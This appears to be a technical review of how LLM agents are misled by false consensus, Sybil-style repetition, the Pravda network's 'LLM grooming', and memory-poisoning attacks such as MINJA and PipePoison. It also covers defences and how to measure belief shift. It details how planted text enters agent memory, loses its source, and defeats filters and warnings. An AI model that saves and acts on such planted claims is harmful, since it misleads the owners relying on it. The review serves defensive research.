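Suppose an agent gives a false claim 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds the claim on ten sites. Each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten sites made separate observations, the agent should multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises its confidence to 99%. If nine sites copied the tenth, the agent should only double the odds, which raises its confidence to 18%.

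An agent seldom knows which case it is in, but even a slight suspicion of copying should have a large effect. Suppose each observer is right two times in three, which gives the likelihood ratio of 2, and each site would have published a denial if its information had pointed the other way. Let *c* be the probability that all ten reports come from one observation. The likelihood ratio of ten matching reports is then

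$$\frac{(1-c)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}+c\,\tfrac{2}{3}}{(1-c)\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10}+c\,\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

| Probability that all ten are copies | Likelihood ratio of the ten reports | Confidence, starting from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.18 |

A 1% suspicion removes most of the effect because ten independent observers of this quality would all be right about a true claim only 1.7% of the time. Perfect agreement among mediocre sources is therefore a sign that they aren't independent.

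An attacker can produce false agreement by opening many accounts. Security researchers call these Sybil identities, after John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can almost always pose as many. The publishing accounts in Generative Montage are Sybil identities, but Hu and colleagues didn't test the attack with a single account, so it is unclear how much the extra ones contributed.

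False agreement can also arise among honest agents. One form is called an informational cascade, a term from a 1992 paper by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Suppose agents judge a claim in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agents call the claim true, a third agent whose own evidence points the other way has two observations against one, so it sensibly agrees with them. Because the third agent would agree whatever its evidence showed, the fourth learns nothing from its verdict and faces the same choice, as does every later agent. An attacker who controls the first two agents can therefore decide the outcome. Even without an attacker, if agents follow their own evidence when the two sides balance, the group settles on the wrong answer about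 16% of the time, however large it is, whereas a majority of a hundred agents who judged separately would almost never be wrong.

Using different models does not prevent false agreement if they all read the same planted text. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* gives the error rates for a majority vote among three agents. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent.

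In the same study, debate made the models' majority answers less accurate. Luna, Phi-4 and a DeepSeek model read evidence containing a sentence that had already misled Luna, then saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own answers. Hu and colleagues chose 464 cases so that the majority was right in exactly half of them before the debate. Debate turned 55 correct majorities wrong and 11 wrong ones correct, raising the error rate from 50% to 59.5%. They selected these cases to be difficult, so the figures don't predict how often debate fails in ordinary use.

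### The Pravda network

The best-documented real case of mass repetition is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that look independent but republish pro-Kremlin material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that the network's real audience was AI systems and named the tactic "LLM grooming". The group's researchers describe this purpose only as a "potential intent" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

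In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a rate of 5%. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions repeatedly to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers (8%), and four of those used the citation to support a false claim.

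The two rates differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full question set, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They asked five of NewsGuard's questions, three questions about widely debunked claims, and five about narrow claims that appeared in Pravda stories. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 citations of the network in 160 answers, the narrow ones produced 20 in 160, and those about widely debunked claims produced none in 96. Neither study used a sample of what people normally ask, so the rates don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to meet a Pravda claim.

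Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question. The absence of that pattern is good evidence against a general corruption of the models, but weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. An attacker's pages are most likely to be cited where few other pages cover the subject, as the invented hot dog contest showed, so a successful seeding campaign would also show up first on narrow questions. The two explanations are compatible, and Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that someone can create a data void on purpose.

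Both measurements were made in spring 2025, on chatbots that newer models have since replaced. But people are still paying for the method. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an operation that *The Guardian* reported in August 2026, in which an Israeli-funded body posed as an American think tank to influence chatbots. Its website published a hundred reports in nine days, none with a named author. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, the advertising firm that built the site received nearly a million dollars. The spending shows that somebody expects results, but not that the operation changed any chatbot's answers.

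### What a defender can check

A defender can check whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion. Reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official notice establishes it. The follow-up study on Generative Montage introduces Grounded Monitor, a tool that checks for this difference. It labels each post by its relation to the claim and raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote the claim but none would establish it alone. It flagged 91.1% of attack feeds and 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events.

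The tool had more difficulty with true claims promoted in the same style, finding a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of those feeds. Many of the other claims may have been well supported by several posts together, which the tool can't yet assess. Four models' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points when Hu and colleagues gave them the warning and the option to answer "uncertain". However, 158 of the 238 test claims were rumours, so a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on a version of the test with invented names, and lower on the original. Some of the improvement therefore probably came only from the models being more cautious.

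A defender can find the item that most needs checking by removing one item at a time and asking the question again. In the same study, removing the most influential post reversed the verdict in 15.5% of attack feeds, while removing a random post reversed it in 4.8%. Influence alone does not prove manipulation, because good evidence is also influential. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* proposes that when an added sentence reverses a decision, the defender should check separately whether the source supports the sentence and whether the full evidence supports the new decision. Hu and colleagues have not tested this proposal, but the second check directly addresses the mistake in the code example.

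To find out what an attacker left out, an agent needs evidence that the attacker did not choose. The purchasing agent could ask for all hundred delivery records, or draw its own five at random. An agent that follows the news could read posts about an event in time order, from accounts it selected beforehand, and search for reports that contradict its conclusion. If such reports appear only in the agent's own search, the original feed was probably selective.

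When a claim is repeated, the defender should trace each report to the original observation and count that observation once. Removing near-duplicate text catches only crude copying, because a language model can reword one report ten times. Shared links, owners and publication times are better clues to a common origin. Agents that pass on summaries should also record which statements came from a source and which connections an agent added, so that a later agent doesn't count an inference as another observation. A gate on group consensus needs the same record. Without it, treating agreement as a single report is usually safer, but this also discounts honest agreement. Ten laboratories that each ran their own test should count as ten, but the agent can count them that way only if it can see that the tests were separate.

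## Tracing how one exposure becomes a lasting bias

If an agent saves a false claim to persistent memory, it can act on the claim weeks later, even after the attacker has taken down the page it came from. The result is a persistent bias, a shift in belief or source trust that remains after the attacker has stopped.

### From reading to acting

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that falsely names an attacker's server as the official download site for some software. An agent reads the page and saves the claim as an installation note. When its owner later asks it to install the software, the agent retrieves the note and recommends the attacker's server. The attack fails if the agent never saves the claim, if a later memory search returns other notes, or if the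 agent retrieves the note but ignores it.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for outside content to enter long-term memory:

- The content tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and it judges that the content qualifies.
- The context window fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses what it has read into notes.
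- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

Only the first of these needs a command. An agent that chooses for itself what to save can store a false claim that contains no command, because the claim looks like useful knowledge.

A saved claim can then go unused for a long time. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) mixed false memories with ordinary ones and started new conversations. A model that selected relevant memories for each conversation picked the false one in 90% to 95% of conversations on a related subject and 3% to 8% of the others. An assessor who tests the agent only on unrelated subjects after an exposure will therefore probably see nothing wrong. Some systems instead load every memory at the start of a session, so a false one is always in the agent's context.

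### How a claim loses its origin

Dash and colleagues point out that the prompts for condensing a session seldom include an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. A sentence such as "an anonymous forum post claims that the supplier's safety certificate has expired" can become "the supplier's safety certificate has expired" in the summary.

The missing words can make a large difference. If the agent gave the claim a confidence of 0.10 and trusts the forum at 0.6, the post should raise its confidence to 0.14. But if it later reads the bare note and trusts its own notes at 0.95, its confidence rises to 0.68, even though it has learned nothing more about the supplier.

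Summarising can also hide false agreement. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can make a claim more likely to survive summarising by repeating it in different words. In Dash and colleagues' benchmark, this method got the attacker's content into memory in 45.1% of trials on OpenClaw and 85.2% on Hermes, two agent programs. Once the agent merges the copies into one note, a later reader can't tell that the claim seemed important only because someone repeated it.

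One exposure can become a lasting bias without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the testers question the agent in a new one. The agent sometimes recorded the claim in its notes more confidently than the user had stated it. When the testers edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less, so at least part of the problem came from the notes.

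Trusted tools can also hide where a claim came from. If an agent copies the forum's claim into a company database and queries the database a month later, the claim will look like a company record.

### How an agent's own output becomes confirmation

The agent may use its note in a report comparing suppliers, and save the report. The next time the subject comes up, it finds a note and a report that agree. If it treats them as independent sources, each trusted at 0.95, its confidence in the claim rises from 0.68 to 0.98, although both come from one forum post. Each new document it writes on the subject can add to the apparent evidence.

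Dash and colleagues describe a similar loop in Hermes, which revises its saved procedures after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step, such as sending a copy of a file to an outsider, can run without an error, and later revisions can make other steps depend on it. They base this account on the program's design and did not measure whether a poisoned procedure became more entrenched with use. In their tests, Hermes stored a poisoned procedure in 58.3% of trials and followed it in a later session in 61.7% of those.

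The owner can unknowingly take part in the loop. In simulations summarised by Lin and colleagues, agents repeated personal details from a stored profile or took them for granted, and users' replies then reinforced the profile. Lin and colleagues also describe an experiment with agents that learn new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance unless the testers also removed everything derived from those skills.

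### What access the attacks need

Early research assumed a powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker writes entries directly into the agent's memory or document store, and the attack works on questions that contain a trigger the attacker chose. The paper reports that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. Few outsiders have such direct access, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

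Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can plant false records in an agent's memory using only ordinary questions. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory, where the agent saves past questions and its own reasoning as examples to follow. The attacker's questions lead the agent to record a false connection, such as that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves this record and looks up the wrong person. Giving each user a separate memory prevents this attack unless the attacker takes over a user's account.

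The more recent attacks need no contact with the agent. The attacker places text in a document, web page or email and waits for an agent to read it. In the table, PipePoison is Zang and colleagues' attack and MPBench is Dash and colleagues' benchmark.

| Attack or benchmark | Attacker's access | False entry stored | Later behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Writes to the memory or document store | Assumed | Over 80% |
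| MINJA (Dong and colleagues) | Asks questions as a user of a shared memory | 98.2% | 76.8% of test questions |
| Hidden in Memory, preferences and beliefs (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Adds text to a document the user supplies | 64.2–99.8% | 41.0–73.9% of all attempts |
| Hidden in Memory, actions | Same | 6.5–97.0% | 3.0–66.0% of all attempts |
| MPBench on OpenClaw (Dash and colleagues) | Adds text to pages, emails, files or tool results | 34.3% | 17.4% of stored entries |
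| MPBench on Hermes | Same | 66.7% | 64.7% of stored entries |
| PipePoison (Zang and colleagues) | Adds text to outside content the agent reads | 76.1% | 73.4% of all attempts |

All of these figures come from simulations or benchmarks, and the last column mixes different measures. MPBench measures later behaviour only in cases where the agent had stored the entry. Across all attempts, its attacks changed behaviour about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. The Hidden in Memory figures are for later tasks on a related subject. On unrelated tasks, the success rate was at most 5%.

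OpenClaw and Hermes ran on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the large gap between them comes from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its notes after only 2,200 characters, and loads its saved memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw looks something up only when the agent decides to search. The gap is widest for false facts with no command attached. OpenClaw stored 8.3% of them and acted on 5.9% of those, or about one attempt in 200, while Hermes acted on more than one in four. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. But they tested only one model, and in the email, Slack and web tasks they put the attacker's text straight into the input, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

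Filters built for prompt injection were worse at catching these plain claims. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters, detected 84.4% of the attacks that had recognisable commands or similar patterns and 42.5% of those that had neither. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models current in spring 2026. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory, and how often it acted on such a memory after retrieving it for a related task.

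| Model | Saved: preference or belief | Saved: action | Acted on: preference or belief | Acted on: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

A model that rarely saves false memories may still act on those already in its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved very few of the false memories about actions, but when the testers put them in its memory, it acted on 60% of them. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that models accept such a memory because it looks like useful background, such as a preference or a workflow rule, and they can follow it while still doing what the user asked.

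Language models had criticised and rewritten the attack text over many rounds. A cruder attack, which hid the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on both GPT models and never on Claude, but 62% to 79% of the time on the other three models. As with forged evidence, testing models or defences against only simple attacks understates the risk. A carefully tuned warning in the standing instructions reduced the rate at which Kimi saved false preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the warning, raised it to 64.6%.

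Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on public chat products. It planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked attacks that already worked in the main tests, so these results confirm that deployed products have the weakness but don't show how often attacks succeed in general.

Zang and colleagues point out that the steps of a memory attack can work against each other. In their tests of four earlier attacks, agents saved 59.4% of the false claims, but only 47.3% when the notes included extra words to help them match future questions. The agents' own rewriting then lowered retrieval of the notes from 93.1% to 77.9%. The PipePoison attack tests each draft on the attacker's own copies of common agent systems and revises it to fix whichever step is failing. It succeeded in 73.4% of cases, compared with 54.3%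 for the best earlier attack. It still succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases when the victim's software and models both differed from those the attacker had practised on.

These rates are for cases where the agent reads the planted text, which was one of three results a tool returned. When the tool returned ten results, success fell to about half.

### When legitimate memories protect an agent

The poisoned entry has to compete with whatever else the agent remembers. Dong and colleagues saw signs of this on the hospital dataset MIMIC-III, where MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100. They suggest this happened because questions in the dataset are short and much the same for every patient, so records about other patients crowd out the false ones. But on a second hospital dataset, the success rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and in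 a simulated web shop it hardly changed.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026), which tested MINJA on a health-record agent. The agent started with either an empty memory or six legitimate entries, two of them correct answers about the patient under attack and four on general health questions. It retrieved the memories whose spelling was closest to the new question. The test used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a stay in intensive care, and 50 wordings of the false instruction.

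| Starting memory | Memories retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

In the first two rows, the attacker sent two queries before an honest user asked the question. In the last two, the attacker sent four, but this made no significant difference when the agent retrieved only three memories. The protection seems to have worked differently in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent retrieved the false instruction only 26.67% of the time, because the correct entries were a closer match. With Llama, the agent retrieved it 99.95% of the time, but the model followed the correct examples.

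Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system would be very hard to attack because it would hold millions of records, but this goes further than their results. Millions of records on other patients may do little to protect a patient with no correct entries. The attacker in their study also sent at most four queries, while Dong and colleagues sent 15 for each pair of patients.

PipePoison is also evidence that having many legitimate entries doesn't reliably protect a memory. Its 73.4% success rate was against memories with 1,000 legitimate entries, including the correct answers. With 3,000 entries, it still succeeded 59% to 69% of the time. Zang and colleagues also adapted MINJA to work through outside content, and it succeeded 48.2% of the time against 1,000 entries. These results most likely differ from the health-record study's because of how memories are retrieved. When an agent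 retrieves three memories by spelling, six well-matched entries can outrank a false one. When it searches by meaning, an attacker who knows the subject can write text that ranks highly however many other entries there are.

The two studies do agree that retrieving fewer memories helps. PipePoison's success rate fell from 67–73% to 34–39% when the agent retrieved one memory instead of five, although this also left the agent with less legitimate experience to draw on. A defender can combine this with storing correct entries that closely match the most important questions.

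### Two defences that relied on the model's judgement

Sunil and colleagues also designed two defences. One of them, input/output moderation, checks the question for suspicious phrases and the agent's code for dangerous operations. A language model can be added as an extra check. The agent saves the result only if its combined score is high enough. They report no separate results for this defence.

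Memory sanitization gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, lowers the score as the memory ages, and ignores low-scoring memories at retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 memories that reached it, which kept the memory clean but left it empty, so the agent got no benefit from it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each of them a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were malicious, and the retrieval filter would have let all 54 through.

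These scores came partly from comparing the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. The method still failed because it also depended on the model's assessment of the text, and a plausible reason for switching patient numbers was enough to get the maximum score. Sunil and colleagues propose checking such a change against a reference database that the agent can't alter.

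Zang and colleagues tested eight other defences, and PipePoison still succeeded in 41–66% of cases. Resolving conflicts between memories worked best, reducing the success rate to 41–48%. Labels that marked memories as coming from tools reduced it to 51–56%. The agents still retrieved the labelled notes but were less likely to act on them. The attacker didn't know about any of these defences, so an attack adapted to them might succeed more often.

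### Asking to be remembered as a trusted source

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers reported that companies were already trying to plant memories in their website visitors' AI assistants. The researchers called this AI Recommendation Poisoning. When a visitor clicked a link, often a button offering an AI summary, the visitor's own assistant opened with a prompt already filled in. The prompt included a request to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

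Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants saved the preference or how many users later received biased advice. It said it had added protections to its Copilot assistant and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest aims to plant, but their success rates don't apply directly here because their text came from a document. A prompt in a link arrives as if the user had typed it, which gives the assistant more reason to follow it.

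According to one assessment from November 2026, criminals did not yet use memory poisoning widely. Microsoft's findings are compatible with that, since they concern businesses promoting themselves. But a lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks through documents are rare. A planted note may do nothing for months, and an owner who then gets bad advice has little reason to connect it with a file the agent once read.

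The companies were asking for something more useful than belief in a single claim. A planted fact changes one belief, while a planted preference changes how far the agent moves each time the source reports something. If a memory raises source trust from *r* to *r*′, every later report in favour of a claim adds an extra

$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'}-\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

to the log-odds of that claim. Raising trust from 0.6 to 0.95 adds about 2.5. A post on the company's blog that should have moved the agent from 0.50 to 0.60 now moves it to 0.95, and so does the next post, on a different subject. Microsoft did not measure how much weight assistants gave to a source they had saved as trusted, so 0.95 is only an illustration, but even a smaller increase would apply to every later report.

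Planting a preference is also easier for the attacker than planting a useful fact, which requires guessing what the owner will ask. Once the agent trusts a company as a source on investments, the company can wait for the questions and publish its answers later, without touching the agent's memory again. The preference is relevant to every question about investments, so the agent is likely to retrieve it often. It is also harder to check than a fact such as whether a certificate has expired, because the agent has no record to consult on whether a company deserves trust.

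The preference can also make the agent discount honest sources that disagree with the company. If the owner finds and deletes the preference, the agent may still hold every claim it accepted from the company in the meantime, saved as separate notes that no longer include their source.

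## Measuring how far an agent's beliefs can be moved

To find out how much bias an attack leaves, an assessor has to measure the agent's beliefs before the attack, straight after it, and again once the attacker has stopped. The assessor runs trials on copies of the agent that all start with the same realistic memory, so one trial can't affect the next.

### The test procedure

1. Choose claims with known answers. Include false claims an attacker would want the agent to accept, true claims the agent currently gets wrong, and unrelated claims that should not change.
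2. Record the agent's confidence in each claim, and what it does in a task that depends on the claim, such as which account it pays. Use a separate session for each, because an agent that has just stated a probability may act to match it.
3. Expose some of the copies to the attack, using a route that a real attacker could use. Give the others, the control group, honest material of similar length on the same subject.
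4. Repeat the measurements on both groups.
5. Stop the attack, remove the attacker's material from every source outside the agent, and measure again after a delay.
6. Give the agent a true correction from a source it has good reason to trust. Measure at once and again in a later session.

For most agents, the number of days that pass matters less than what happens during them. Starting a new session, condensing notes or doing other work can each change a belief, so the assessor should measure after each of these. Step 6 includes a later session because a correction may be in the agent's context window while the false note is still in its memory, so the agent can answer correctly in the current session and wrongly in a later one.

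Lin and colleagues point out that slightly biased memories can build up and change an agent's behaviour long before a filter flags any one of them. Counting suspicious memories therefore can't replace measuring how far the agent's beliefs have moved.

### What to calculate

The belief shift is the change in log-odds between two measurements:

$$\text{belief shift} \;=\; \ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}\;-\;\ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

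In log-odds, moving a belief from 0.50 to 0.60 is a shift of 0.41, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.99 is a shift of 1.65 and takes much stronger evidence. Log-odds shifts can also be compared with Bayes' rule, under which one report from a source trusted at 0.8 should produce a shift of 1.39. Ratings such as MisBelief's five-point belief scale can't be converted to log-odds.

An agent that reports a confidence of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the assessor needs a cut-off at each end. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used 0.0001 and 0.9999. An upper cut-off of 0.9999 turns an answer of "100%" into log-odds of 9.2, while 0.99 turns it into 4.6. A few such answers can dominate the mean, so it is safer to report the median as well.

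Suppose the agent starts with 10% confidence in a false claim, and the test gives these invented results:

| Time of measurement | Attacked copies | Control copies | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After exposure | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| New session, attack over | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.73 |
| After a true correction | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The attacked copies shifted by 2.60 in the first step, while the control copies shifted by 0.81 without an attack, so the attack accounts for a shift of 1.79. After the correction, 1.10 of that shift (61%) remains, even though the agent now says the claim is probably false.

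Three other measures count outcomes:

- The rate of changed decisions is the share of tasks in which the agent acts differently from before, minus the same share in the control group.
- The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's aim is reached. An agent that switches from the best supplier to one the attacker has no interest in has changed its decision, but the attack has failed.
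- Acceptance of true corrections is the share of trials in which an agent that starts out wrong changes its mind after honest evidence strong enough to justify it.

### Why stated confidence and behaviour can disagree

Even a perfectly consistent agent can change its beliefs a lot without changing its actions. If it acts on a claim only when its confidence is above 0.5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.40 doesn't change its decision but a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 does, even though the first shift is about eleven times as large in log-odds.

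Real agents are also inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The models had to state a probability in some questions and make a decision or a bet in others. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, but for weak models it had much less. Weak models also treated equivalent choices differently, often needing more confidence to act when the choice was described as a bet.

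Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate sessions on four medical tasks. Adding a model's diagnosis to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models therefore used some information in their diagnoses that their stated probabilities left out.

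Stated confidence may also reflect an agent's commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, gave their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or withdraw it. Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. A fall in stated confidence is still useful to an assessor, because it probably means the agent is less willing to act. But it is weak evidence about accuracy, which is one reason to use claims with known answers.

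Some models' stated confidence is too high to be useful. Kumaran found that, on one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 in over 98% of its answers, which leaves almost no room to measure an increase. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned models it tested on difficult ten-choice questions stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. In the same study, software sometimes couldn't extract a confidence figure from a model's reply. If an attack makes such replies more common, dropping them could hide part of its effect, so the assessor should count them separately. For models with overconfident or missing figures, asking the question many times and counting the answers may give a better baseline.

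### Drift without an attacker

An agent's beliefs can change just from reading or talking. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. They also gave the models jobs in which choosing a tool implied an opinion, and used GPT-5-mini to judge which opinion each choice reflected.

In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and safety questions. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive political writing and then answered 51 survey questions. In the research task, they searched for material themselves. The table gives the percentages of stated opinions and of actions that changed.

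| Model | Stated: reading | Stated: research | Stated: debate | Actions: reading | Actions: research | Actions: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 54.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 24.9 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | – | 25.6 | 23.6 | – |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | – | 23.3 | 24.7 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
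| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 23.9 |

The debates included a deliberate attempt to persuade, so the reading and research columns are better evidence of ordinary drift. The questions have no agreed answers, so a change isn't necessarily a mistake. But without a control group, an assessor who saw 27% of an agent's answers change after an attack couldn't tell whether the attack had changed more answers than reading a long book would have.

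Some of these changes may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time. The noise is probably small for GPT-5's stated opinions on the survey questions, since only 1.7% of them changed after research. For four of the six models, the share of actions that changed after reading was within two percentage points of the share that changed after research, although stated opinions usually changed much more after reading. Tool choices, or GPT-5-mini's judgements of them, may vary by roughly that much even without any reading or research. A control group that does nothing between the two measurements would show how much they vary.

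The cause of the drift is also unclear. Geng and colleagues repeated part of the reading test after hiding up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a survey question. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, compared with 90% with the full texts. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than what it says about the particular question. The test covered only three conservative and three progressive works, and the method for finding related sentences may have missed some. Still, the result suggests that the control group's material should match the attack in tone as well as subject.

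Geng and colleagues found that in debates and persuasion, stated opinions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that stops after two rounds may therefore underestimate the effect on behaviour. The study measured these changes only right after the conversations, so its results don't show how long they last.

### Separating drift from justified change

An agent that never changes its mind doesn't drift, but it can't learn either. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests for both problems, though it measures how well a model tracks a user's beliefs, not how well it protects its own. The benchmark has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each, about health, politics, personal values and products. People wrote 40% of the histories and a language model generated the rest. In some conversations, the user changes their mind after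 seeing new evidence. In others, there is no new evidence, and the model's record of the user's beliefs should stay the same.

The most useful of its four measures for an assessor is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

$$\text{ESI} \;=\; P(\text{update}\mid\text{new evidence})\;-\;P(\text{update}\mid\text{no new evidence})$$

An update is a change of more than 0.15 in the model's record of the user's views, which scores several dimensions from −1 to 1. A model scores 0 if it always updates or never updates. When the models could retrieve past conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 3 8B 0.19. These models are old, but the same subtraction would work for an agent's own beliefs. One group of trials would present honest evidence, and the other would present irrelevant or repeated material.

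Myakala and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that models face a trade-off between resisting drift and accepting real changes. GPT-4o fits this pattern, as it was best at following real changes (0.83 out of 1) and among the worst at resisting drift (0.61). Among the other six models, however, those that followed real changes better generally resisted drift better too. The drift score is also doubtful. It compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's, so if the user's beliefs don't change, the published formula gives a perfect score however far the model drifts.

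### Testing attacks on memory

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark of 1,227 cases in which an attacker plants a false fact, preference, instruction or task state in an agent's memory. The planted text arrives from a user, a tool or another agent. The attacks come in three forms:

- A direct attack uses one record that is harmful on its face.
- A split attack uses several records that look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.
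- A dormant attack uses a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a month-end report.

Gao and colleagues ran each case with and without the planted text on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three memory systems. One system stored passages intact, one extracted separate facts, and one kept layered summaries. The agents did the task correctly 94.4% of the time without the planted text, but gave the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time when it was present, ranging from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. The system that stored passages intact was the most vulnerable, and the one that extracted facts was the least vulnerable.

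The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded under some of the defences. The first two defences examine a record when the agent is about to save it.

| Defence | Tasks correct, no attack | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Check for consistency with existing memories | 93.7 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model judges each record | 93.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
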